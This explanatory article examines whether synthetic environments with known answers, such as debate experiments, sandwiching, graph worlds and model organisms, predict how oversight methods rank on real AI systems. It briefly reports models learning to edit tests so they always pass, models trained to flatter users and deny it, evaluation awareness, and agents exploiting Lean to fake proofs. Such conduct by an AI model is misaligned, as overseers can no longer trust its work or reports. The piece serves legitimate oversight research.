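# Do results from synthetic test environments with hidden structure hold for real AI systems?

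## What is a test environment with hidden structure, and why do researchers build one?

A synthetic environment is a test setting that researchers build and whose workings they can specify. It has hidden structure if its designer knows facts and dependencies that the system under test does not see, such as which of two answers is right or which undesired behaviour somebody trained into a model. AI researchers use these environments to compare methods for training, overseeing or auditing models. Because the designer knows the right answers (the ground truth), they can score every method. They hope that the method with the best score is also the best choice for a real system, where nobody knows the answers.

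### Tasks that nobody can check

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from tasks with checkable results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that is much harder to check, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with several plausible options. It also has unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. No program checks whether the agent follows these rules, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work. Mistakes in the reward can also teach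 models to be dishonest. In slightly misconfigured coding environments, models often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty has spread to settings unrelated to code.

When no program can supply the reward, developers usually collect human comparisons of outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer and scores outputs in their place. They use these scores in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model for a narrower purpose. If the human raters cannot tell a sound paper from a merely plausible one, the reward model learns their mistakes along with their preferences.

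Scalable oversight seeks supervision that stays reliable beyond that point. Much of this work concerns oversight protocols, which are rules for how a weaker judge (a person or a model) can get reliable verdicts from stronger systems. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The result depends heavily on that condition. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that it amounts to finding that a judge does better when given both sides of a case than when given only the wrong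 side half the time.

To test whether debate beats consultancy, researchers must count how often the judge reaches the correct verdict, which requires knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows them for the tasks that oversight is meant for. Researchers therefore choose a task they can answer and withhold from the judge the information needed to answer it.

### Who knows what

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) shows the different viewpoints. Two language models read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, the two answers, the arguments and any quotations, but never the story. A software tool checks the quotations against the story. The designers have the story and the answer key.

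An observer of a real system is in a worse position than the judge in the experiment. The designers chose what to hide from the judge and can reveal it whenever they like. A developer who receives a research paper from an AI agent can read the paper and the agent's defence of it, but has no answer key to check the verdict against afterwards, and nobody can list the facts on which the right verdict depends. A model may also recognise that it is in a test, even though the designers meant to hide this from it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

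Khan and colleagues know the right answer to each question, but they did not specify why a given argument sways a given judge. Designers of other environments specify more, and the four main families of environments differ mainly in how much the designer knows.

### Four families

The most fully specified environments are abstract graph worlds. A designer builds a graph whose nodes are claims, decides which claims are true, and sets how much each claim helps establish its neighbours. Very small neural networks then explore the graph, seeing only part of it, under whichever reward rules the designer wants to compare. These worlds contain no language, so training takes little compute and the graph can be as large as the designer likes.

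Some test environments use simulated feedback instead of human raters. In some experiments, a fixed scoring model called a gold reward model represents true human preferences, and the training methods being compared get only limited or noisy access to it. AlpacaFarm uses language models prompted to act as raters. Both approaches let researchers test many training methods without paying for new human ratings each time.

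In experiments like the story experiment, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds per question and capped each transcript at 900 words, so that no protocol could do better just by giving the judge more to read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges did so 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Khan and colleagues caution that greater access to information is only one way in which a future model may be stronger than its supervisor. Other designs put the judge at a different disadvantage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but is less able than the model that produced the answer. Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge. Debaters can close the gap in the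 story experiment by quoting the text, but quoting does not make a weak judge better at mathematics.

Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known undesired behaviour so that they can test tools for finding or removing it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. For example, a designer might fine-tune a model to agree with whatever the user believes and to deny this when asked, then give it to an auditor who has not been told what to look for. AuditBench is a collection of such models. The designer knows which behaviour the training targeted, but not how the network produces it or what else the training changed.

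### Sandwiching

Researchers can also get a ground truth without building an environment. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed finding tasks on which a model already outperforms ordinary people but not experts, an arrangement she named sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using any technique that doesn't rely on experts or their writing. Experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they judge how well the non-experts did. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give sound medical advice without consulting clinicians or the medical literature.

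Bowman and colleagues tested a relaxed version of sandwiching. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about short stories with five minutes for each, although reading a story takes 15 to 30. Participants who used the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided performance by up to 36. The trial was small, with five people per task and 100 questions, and it excluded one person from each group for being too good. The person excluded from the exam group scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others. Sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, so the exclusions fit the design, but they also show how narrow the range of suitable ability can be.

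Researchers still use this design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software development. It measures an oversight technique by the gap between a model's performance under non-expert supervision and its performance under expert supervision.

Sandwiching has an advantage over a synthetic environment because the model, the people and the task are all real. But once a model surpasses the experts on a task, no one can do the final check, and researchers can only extrapolate from easier tasks. A graph world doesn't have this limit, because the designer fixes the answers before anyone starts work on the problem.

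### Proofs about debate

Theorists avoid the need for experts by treating human judgement as an oracle, a function that takes a question coded as a string of bits and returns yes or no. They then ask how hard a problem a judge can settle with few calls to the oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

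The main obstacle has been the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims it is prime. He divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains none. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so they also know that one of these claims is false. But the honest debater cannot win, even though she is right, because she would have to factor the number to say which claim is false, and no efficient way to do that is known.

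In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater breaks the claim into sub-claims, and the other only assigns probabilities to them and does well unless the first can show where those probabilities are wrong. The method requires the decomposition to be stable, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on small errors in the sub-answers. Formally, a decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρε.

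Li and colleagues, whose newer protocol covers the same class of problems, give the example of a debater who defends a modelling assumption on the grounds that most papers in the field, two thirds of them, support it. If there is actually no majority, at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers must be misreported. An opponent who picks at random among the claimed supporters then picks a misreported one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, which corresponds to ρ = 4. If the debater had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could overturn the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the opponent win by showing that the claim is that fragile. When the debate descends through *d* levels of sub-claims, the opponent catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, while the full tree, at 99 sub-claims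 per step, would have 970,299 end points.

The 2025 protocol's guarantee holds on average over a range of questions, while the guarantee from Li and colleagues holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use substantially fewer queries. So a proof can also rank protocols, and at any problem size, but it ranks them on a mathematical system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether real disputes have stable decompositions, and under their protocol a debater with a correct but delicate argument loses. They also leave systematic errors in human judgement to later work. The optimality result assumes a black box, so a better protocol may exist if human judgement has structure that a protocol could exploit. Proofs can also contain errors, and the 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper corrects one in its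 main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability.

### Three meanings of "the result carries over"

A synthetic environment can provide answers at any size, without the assumptions a theorem would require. But its designer chose its structure, and the target system (the real system the method is being chosen for) may have a different one. Whether a result carries over then depends on what it is used for.

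Researchers may want the scores to carry over, so that a method with 90% accuracy in the environment has about 90% on the target. They may want only the order to carry over, so that if method A beats method B in the environment, it also beats B on the target. This is called ranking transfer. Or they may want only the best method in the environment to be the best on the target, even if the other methods rank differently. The invented figures below show the percentage accuracy of three methods in one environment and on three possible targets.

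| Method | Synthetic environment | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| B | 80 | 61 | 52 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 58 | 50 |

On target 1, every score is wrong by at least 15 points, but the order is unchanged, so A is still the best choice. On target 2, B and C swap places, which doesn't matter to someone who needs only one method but misleads someone who has to fall back on the runner-up. On target 3, the method that scored best in the environment is no longer the best. It scores 64 and the best available method scores 70, so the selection regret, which is the gap between the two, is 6 points. Small errors can also change the order. If three methods score 81, 80 and 79 in the environment and 79, 80 and 81 on the target, no score is off by more than two points, but the order is reversed.

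In the story experiment, model judges and human judges differ in accuracy by 12 to 24 points, but both are most accurate with debate, less accurate with consultancy and least accurate with no help. This is a modest real case of transfer, but only between two kinds of judge on one kind of task, so it provides little evidence about research papers.

How oversight protocols rank also depends on how they are scored. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly pick the right answer (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics), so scoring by judge accuracy would rank this protocol above genuine ones with weak judges, even though it provides no oversight. They propose scoring a protocol by how much better a model does when it argues for the truth than when it argues for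 a falsehood. The imagined protocol would then score zero, because the judge believes the model either way.

If a target is harder than the environment by the same amount for every method, the methods keep the same ranking. The ranking can change if there is an interaction, meaning an effect that depends on two factors together, such as a method that helps in one kind of environment and harms in another. Khan and colleagues found an interaction between persuasive skill and protocol, in which more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate and more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. That interaction widened debate's lead, but another could reverse a lead. Sudhir and colleagues raise the possibility that the mechanisms that do well in such experiments work that well only in domains where ground truth is available. Ground truth is available in every synthetic environment, so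 adding more of them would not reveal the problem.

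## How is such an environment built and used to compare oversight methods?

Abstract graph worlds give the designer the most control. The most detailed recipe for building one is a technique its developers call synthetic scalable oversight. They posted it on the forum LessWrong, whose *Scalable Oversight* topic page dates the proposal to 14 July 2026. Their code, AgoraForge, is on GitHub under the name stagiralabs. Ten months earlier, Ahuja (2025) announced in *Agora* a market in which agents add proofs to a shared library and trade assets whose value depends on how the library grows. The two projects have similar names and both refer to the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, but that does not establish that the same people built them.

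The developers imagine a laboratory that wants to train an AI system to do advanced alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend). Nobody can tell whether the system's results are right, so the laboratory has several models criticise each other's work and bases their rewards on the arguments. It then has to choose a protocol, the set of rules for these arguments. Experiments with known answers don't cover problems this hard, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that researchers may not be able to prove the stability that theoretical guarantees require. A graph world replaces conditions like stability with statistical assumptions, such as how many other claims a typical claim bears on and how strongly. The developers then ask whether a protocol succeeds with high probability on random graphs that have those statistics.

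The proposed method is to choose a kind of graph, choose a random process that generates such graphs, train small agents inside them, and search for better rules. So far it has been carried out for mathematics and only sketched for debate.

### Mathematics as a graph

In the real task, several AI agents try to prove a list of target statements in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each agent has a private scratchpad, and all the agents share a public library. The designer wants to know how to reward them. If every agent earns a reward whenever anyone proves a target, the agents have a reason to share their work but also to leave the proving to others. If only the agent that finds the proof earns a reward, each agent has a reason to keep useful intermediate results to itself.

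The synthetic version contains no actual mathematics. Each theorem has a fixed truth value that the agents cannot see, and it adds two nodes to the graph, one for the statement and one for its negation, which logicians call literals. The weight on the link from one literal to another sets how much easier the second is to prove for an agent that already has a proof of the first.

At each step, an agent can try to prove a literal from others with known proofs, conjecture a new statement from existing ones, or estimate whether a literal is true and which others might help prove it. The graph determines the outcome of these actions. Agents can also publish statements and proofs and send signals that affect rewards. An agent sees only the part of the graph it has uncovered, and only a fixed number of theorems at a time. It can therefore waste effort on statements that turn out not to be useful,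 or on a result that another agent has proven but not published.

Real projects have similar problems. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes the platform on which Claude, Anthropic's language model, formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Early attempts without the platform failed because agents duplicated work and lost track of dependencies. Agents in the graph world can also duplicate work, since they have private libraries. It is less clear how they could lose track of dependencies, because the environment records what helps to prove what.

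The developers considered other graphs for the same task. Proofs could be separate nodes, since one proof of a theorem may generalise better than another. A link could join more than two statements, to represent techniques that help only in combination. The graph could also separate the difficulty of thinking of a statement from the difficulty of proving it. The developers don't claim that their version is the best. The choice of graph affects which reward rules can do well. For example, if the graph can't represent a second, more general proof, a rule that encourages agents to look for one will show no benefit.

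### Choosing the random graphs

A result from one hand-drawn graph might depend on quirks of that graph, so the designer generates new graphs from a random process. Many real networks, including the internet and academic citations, are roughly scale-free, which means that most nodes have few links and a few nodes have very many. The developers expect mathematics to look similar, so they connect theorems with the Barabási-Albert model, which grows a graph one node at a time. Each new node links to a fixed number of existing ones, and the probability of choosing a node is proportional to the number of links it already has. For example, a theorem with 20 links is ten times as likely to get the next link as a theorem with 2. Some theorems therefore become central results while others stay on the periphery.

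This fixes which theorems bear on each other, but not which are true or how heavy the links are. For these the developers use a factor graph, which describes the joint probability of many variables as a product of simple parts. Each part, or factor, depends on a few of the variables and gives a higher number to combinations that should be more common. The probability of a complete assignment of values is

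P(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/Z) · f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

where f₁ to fₘ are the factors and Z is the sum of the products over all possible assignments, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In an example with two theorems, X and Y, one factor equals 2 if X is true and 1 if it is false. Another equals 3 if both theorems are true and 1 otherwise. The product of the factors is 6 if both theorems are true, 2 if only X is true, 1 if only Y is true and 1 if neither is true, so the sum of the products, Z, is 10. X is therefore true with probability (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8, and Y with probability (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7. Without the second factor, the probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.5, so coupling the theorems makes both more likely to be true.

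The developers' factors do the same for a larger graph. Some make a particular literal more likely to be true or a particular link heavier. Others make a literal more likely to be true if a true literal has a heavy link to it. One random sample from the whole distribution then fixes every truth value and weight in the environment.

### Calibration data

The developers consider an accurate distribution the most important part of the technique and the hardest to achieve. For mathematics, a designer can measure how theorems depend on each other in mathlib, a large community library of Lean proofs, and tune the random process to match. But mathlib contains only what its contributors considered worth including. It omits duplicate proofs, because one is enough to show that a theorem is correct, whereas mathematicians often have several proofs of a result that generalise in different ways. It also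 omits useless theorems, such as 48,213 + 1 = 48,214.

Leaving useless theorems out of a synthetic graph can change which reward rule performs best. In real mathematics, a rule that rewards agents for proving anything at all would let them collect rewards for trivial sums forever without approaching a target. But if the graph contains only theorems that somebody found worth recording, an agent that proves whatever is easiest will often make progress by accident, because a much larger share of the provable statements help with a target. The developers therefore insist that the graph contain near-useless theorems, since otherwise this rule looks competitive.

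Records of individual Lean projects have similar gaps. The dependency graph of a project to formalise the prime number theorem shows which results each proof uses, but it leaves out alternative proofs and which theorems gave someone the idea for others, so its links are sparse.

The developers suggest asking language models to list many statements relevant to a problem and indicate how they bear on each other. This costs much more than collecting data from an existing library but gives a less selective sample. They also suggest giving the same task to models of different ability. Weaker models are likely to touch on more unrelated ideas before they finish, so a designer could use the trend from strong to weak models to extrapolate to ideas that even a weak model wouldn't mention. In both methods, the selection comes from the language models instead of the library's contributors, and somebody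 would have to check how close it is to the real range of possible arguments. The logs of large projects such as the Fermat formalisation might help, if they include abandoned attempts.

### Training the agents

The designer now picks a reward rule and trains agents under it. The developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change an agent's behaviour. Their agents are graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and pass information along its links. One network chooses actions, and another predicts future reward to steady training. Together they have fewer than 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), and dozens of full training runs took minutes on a machine with eight GPUs.

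The comparison requires training the agents because a reward rule's weaknesses may appear only once agents learn to exploit it. For example, a rule that rewards any proof does no harm if the agents follow a script that ignores rewards, but it fails when they learn that trivial proofs are the quickest way to be rewarded.

A rule's score is the number of targets its trained agents prove, discounted by time, so an early proof counts for more than a late one. If the discount were 1% per step, a target proven at step 10 would count for 0.90 and one proven at step 100 for 0.37.

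### Searching for better rules

Because each evaluation takes little compute, a computer can also search for new rules. This requires a common format for rules as different as a shared reward, an agent's offer to pay for an intermediate result, and a prediction market on whether a theorem is true. The developers give each agent a short list of numbers for each public literal. These numbers serve as the rule's memory and might record a payment that the agent has promised or an estimate of how much it helped to find the literal. At each step the agents send signals about literals, and the environment supplies facts, such as whether the agent has just proven the literal and whether the literal is a target. The rule itself is a neural network with fewer than 500 parameters. It computes new memory values and rewards from the current memory, the signals and the facts, and changing its parameters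 changes the rule.

The developers had the most success with a search algorithm called SHADE, which maintains a population of candidate rules. It creates a new candidate by adding scaled differences between existing candidates to one of them, and keeps the new candidate if it scores at least as well as the one it would replace. It also adjusts the size of these changes based on what has worked before. Each candidate needs its own trained agents. At 50 training runs every ten minutes, for example, the roughly 4,000 rules in the developers' search would take about 13 hours. The developers then compared the best rule with three they had designed by hand.

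| Rule | How agents earn rewards |
|---|---|
| Collaborative | The whole team earns a reward when any agent proves a target |
| Market | Agents take part in a prediction market |
| Bounty | An agent earns a reward for proving any statement |
| Learned | The network from the search sets the rewards |

The learned rule beat the other three. However, the developers note that such a rule may be hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to guess whether it would work elsewhere. The learned rule consists of several hundred numbers, so people can't reason about how language models might respond to it as they can with the collaborative rule. A search through thousands of rules can also select one that happens to suit the simulation.

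Researchers could now test this ranking in real systems. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial marketplace in which AI agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions, and gradually specialise. The institute's researchers have applied it to tasks including mathematics, finance and hardware design. In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh report preliminary experiments in which language-model agents prove theorems and market signals coordinate their work. They ask whether selection by profit and loss produces more profitable groups of agents. The synthetic comparison instead tests whether a market proves more targets than a shared reward does.

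Real theorem proving also carries a risk of false proofs, which the graph omits. When Ahuja announced Agora, Jason Rute replied that an agent might use a known exploit in Lean to "prove" a theorem, on purpose or by accident. Ahuja agreed that this was a concern, called the existing security flimsy, and mentioned the idea of paying a reviewer agent to catch cheating. In the graph world, the environment decides whether a proof succeeds, so a reviewer would have nothing to catch. A rule that pays for review would therefore do worse than the same rule without review, even if review were worth its cost with real agents.

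### Debate as a graph

The developers' proposal for debate also uses a factor graph, but this one represents the judge's opinions. Each node is a claim, and the factors represent how confident the judge is in individual claims and how the judge thinks claims bear on each other. The first debater chooses whether to argue for or against a target claim, the second has to argue the opposite, and they take turns adding claims to the transcript. At the end, the environment keeps only the disclosed claims and the factors that connect them, uses these to compute the target's probability, and rewards the debaters based on the result.

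The developers define ground truth as what the judge would conclude from all possible arguments, which is the target's probability in the complete graph. If trained debaters bring the judge close to that probability, the developers would expect ordinary debate to work in practice.

A simplified example is easiest to follow in log-odds, which express a probability *p* as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the contributions of separate pieces of evidence add up. Suppose that the target is a theory about voters, that it starts at 0, and that the judge takes every disclosed claim as true. (In the full design the judge can doubt a claim, which then has less effect.) There are only two claims:

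- Claim A, that a survey found the effect predicted by the theory, adds 2.
- Claim B, that the survey's sample was biased, subtracts 3, but only when A holds, because the bias is irrelevant to anyone who isn't relying on the survey.

A judge who sees only A ends at 2, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. A judge who sees both A and B ends at 2 − 3 = −1, which is a probability of 0.27. A judge who sees only B stays at 0.5. Since A and B are the only arguments, the ground truth is 0.27.

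In a debate where each side adds one claim, the judge hears both and reaches 0.27, with no error. A consultant who argues for the theory mentions only A, and the judge reaches 0.88, an error of 0.61. A consultant who argues against it has to mention both claims, because B has no effect alone, and the judge again reaches 0.27. If consultants argue each side half the time, the average error is 0.31. With no help, the judge stays at 0.5, an error of 0.23.

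So debate comes first in this small world, followed by no help and then consultancy. In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges did better with a consultant than with no help, so the example matches that experiment only in ranking debate first. One possible reason is that the synthetic judge ignores whatever nobody mentions, while a human judge who hears only one side may suspect that there are objections and discount the argument. The synthetic judge also responds only to which claims are in the transcript, however well they are phrased, whereas persuasive skill made a difference in the story experiment.

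### When the fully informed judge is wrong

Defining ground truth as the judge's fully informed verdict assumes that this verdict is right. Suppose the judge overreacts to claim B, and the bias in the sample justifies subtracting only 1. The right answer is then 2 − 1 = 1 in log-odds, or 0.73, but the fully informed judge still says 0.27. The table shows each protocol's error against both the judge's fully informed verdict and the right answer.

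| Protocol | Judge's probability | Error if the informed verdict (0.27) is right | Error if 0.73 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Consultancy | 0.88 or 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| No help | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Debate falls from first place to last, although the debaters and the judge behave as before. Debate is still the best way to find out what this judge would think after hearing everything, but the judge's informed opinion is no longer the right answer. A designer can't detect this problem from within the environment because the judge's opinions are the only standard in it. The designer could add a second set of weights for how strong the evidence really is, but would then need to know how real judges' errors are distributed.

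The developers' design for experimental research avoids part of this difficulty. Some of the nodes are experiments, whose results the environment fixes at the start. Agents can propose arguments and experiments, and can run an experiment if the rules give them the budget for it. The rules are then used to predict the results of certain target experiments, and are scored on the accuracy of these predictions minus the budget the agents used on experiments. An experiment's result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, so a judge's bias can't be mistaken for the truth. This helps only with questions that an experiment can settle.

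### Why clustering matters

Even with a perfect judge, the ranking of oversight methods can depend on how the arguments connect to each other. The developers warn that a debate protocol might look excellent when arguments are highly clustered and terrible when they are not. Clustering measures how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. In a debate, it is high when claims that bear on the target also bear on one another.

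A second invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Three claims each add 1 to the log-odds of the target, and an objection subtracts 2. The judge rates every claim separately under protocol P, which then adds up the ratings. Under protocol Q, the judge considers claims together but has time for only one from each side. P gives log-odds of 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, a probability of 0.73, while Q gives 1 − 2 = −1, a probability of 0.27.

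If the three supporting claims come from independent studies, the right answer is 0.73 and P wins. If all three come from the same data, they add only 1 in total, so the right answer is 0.27 and Q wins. A designer who generates graphs with too little clustering would therefore choose P for a target system where Q is better. Applying the same correction to every score would not fix this, because which protocol is better depends on the environment.

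The choice of random graph therefore needs its own evidence. The Barabási-Albert model reproduces the hubs of a real citation network but not its tight groups of related nodes, because clustering in the model falls towards zero as the graph grows. The developers chose it for proving theorems and have not committed to a model for debate. They hope that theorists will eventually prove how fast a protocol's error shrinks as debates get longer. But they want empirical work on realistic distributions to come first, because a proof for one type of random graph may not hold for another, such as the Erdős–Rényi model, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link.

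### Comparing protocols

The basic debate model only predicts whether ordinary debate will work. To compare protocols, the developers would reuse the format from mathematics. The rules keep a few numbers for each claim and each debater, which might record that both sides accept the claim or that one disputes its probability. Debaters add claims and send signals, such as a probability for a claim or a request for more evidence. After a fixed number of rounds, the rules select a limited number of claims for the judge to assign probabilities to, then combine all this into a final estimate for the target. Debaters learn to maximise their rewards under a given set of rules, and an outer search looks for the rules whose estimates come closest to the answer from the complete graph.

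Sudhir and colleagues object that earlier experiments on debate do not generalise to other protocols. A common format would answer this objection within the graph world, since one procedure could score every protocol that fits the format. But the format's rules are deterministic, so it doesn't cover prover-estimator debate, which uses randomness. The judge also comes in only at the end, though the developers say a variant could call on the judge several times.

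A more serious assumption in the basic model is that debaters see the whole graph and have unlimited computing power. An honest debater can then always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. This rules out the obfuscated arguments problem, so the comparison would not show prover-estimator debate's main advantage. The developers say they could relax the assumption by adding links that determine how much one argument helps a debater think of another, as the mathematics model does for conjectures.

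### What the developers have not yet tested

The developers have not yet paired their trained agents with real language models. In such a test, the agents' small networks would decide what to do, and language models would do the proving, conjecturing and estimating that the environment now simulates. The developers consider this test the ultimate indicator of whether a synthetic model is accurate. It would show whether the learned rule still beats the collaborative, market and bounty rules on real mathematics.

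The most important milestone proposed for debate is an environment that reproduces the ranking of protocols from natural-language experiments. Such rankings already exist for questions with known answers. For example, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* compares debate, consultancy and direct answering on tasks that include mathematics, coding and logic. Researchers could also check whether the environment reproduces finer details. In the code and logic experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, most of the benefit at test time came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference. A realistic synthetic debate on such tasks should show the same pattern.

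The developers argue that the synthetic experiments should be reliable if their rankings match natural-language rankings wherever those are available. They also expect to revise their environments as they go, so a match would be more convincing for protocols that weren't used to make the revisions. A match on questions with known answers covers only problems that people or current models can solve. Suppose a synthetic environment ranks protocols correctly for debates with 20 relevant claims. To trust its ranking for 20,000 claims, researchers would have to assume that the larger set of arguments has the structure the random process gives it, and no experiment with known answers can check this at that size.

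## How is it measured whether a simulator's ranking carries over?

Robotics provides the most direct tests of ranking transfer. Researchers can run the same policy (the trained program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements) in a simulator and on a physical robot, then compare the scores. The real trials take much longer. In one study of nine navigation policies, they took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

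### Four measures of agreement

Suppose researchers compare *n* methods, and method *i* scores Sᵢ in the simulator and Rᵢ on the robot. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points (Sᵢ, Rᵢ) come to lying on a straight line:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

where S̄ and R̄ are the average scores. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling line, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging simulators by this number, which they named the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. They argue that a simulator doesn't have to be a perfect replica of reality, as long as a method that does better in it also does better on the robot.

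A simulator that overrates every method by 20 points can still have a Pearson correlation of 1 with real results. The correlation can also fall below 1 when the simulator ranks every method correctly. For example, if four methods score 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90 in simulation and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the robot, the correlation is only 0.80.

The Spearman correlation avoids this problem by replacing each score with its rank and computing the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

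ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between method *i*'s two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, object that Spearman ignores how much the misranked methods differ. Swapping two policies that succeed 80% and 79% of the time may only reflect noise in the robot trials, while swapping policies at 80% and 20% is a serious failure. They propose the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV):

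MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator and the robot disagree about which of methods *i* and *j* is better, and 0 if they agree. For each method, this finds the largest real score gap among the pairs that the simulator orders wrongly, and then averages these gaps over all methods. Lower is better, and 0 means that there are no wrongly ordered pairs.

Selection regret concerns only the method that a developer would actually choose:

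regret = maxᵢ Rᵢ − R_c

where *c* is the method with the highest score in the simulator.

### How the measures can disagree

Suppose five methods have real scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. One simulator reproduces these scores but swaps the top two, and another swaps only the bottom two.

| Measure | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.998 | 0.85 |
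| Spearman correlation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MMRV | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Selection regret | 0.02 | 0 |

Each simulator ranks two methods one place off, so Σdᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 for both. The MMRV is (0.02 + 0.02)/5 = 0.008 for the first simulator and (0.20 + 0.20)/5 = 0.08 for the second. The first simulator does better on Pearson and MMRV because it swaps only two nearly equal methods. But a developer who wants only the best method should prefer the second, because it misranks only methods the developer wouldn't use.

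The regret in this example is small, but it can be large even when the rank correlation is fairly high. Suppose a simulator ranks the worst of twenty methods first and orders the rest correctly. A developer who relied on it would deploy the worst method. That method is 19 places from its correct rank and each of the others is one place off, so Σdᵢ² = 19² + 19 = 380 and ρ = 1 − 2,280/7,980 = 0.71.

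MMRV detects that mistake. If the real scores are evenly spaced from 0.95 down to 0, it is 0.52, which is very poor. But it can miss other mistakes. Suppose the best two of twenty methods score 0.90 and 0.50, and the simulator swaps them but ranks everything else correctly. The regret is 0.40, but the MMRV is only (0.40 + 0.40)/20 = 0.04. In general, if there are no ties, a regret of *g* guarantees only that the MMRV is at least 2*g*/*n*. A single mistake with high regret can therefore raise the MMRV very little when there are many methods.

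### Sliding along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested nine policies for steering a small wheeled robot to a given point. The policies differed in their visual input (depth, colour, or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings used to train them. The team ran the robot in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles, and loaded a 3D scan of the room into a simulator called Habitat so that the real and simulated layouts matched. With three layouts, five routes and three repetitions, each policy made 45 runs on the robot and 45 in simulation.

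The first comparison used settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition held entirely in simulation. The Pearson correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603.

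One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Policies had learned to exploit this sliding by cutting corners through spaces they couldn't physically cross. Turning sliding off therefore hurt some policies much more than others. The route score of one policy that used estimated depth fell from 0.80 to 0.44, while another policy's score stayed at 0.37.

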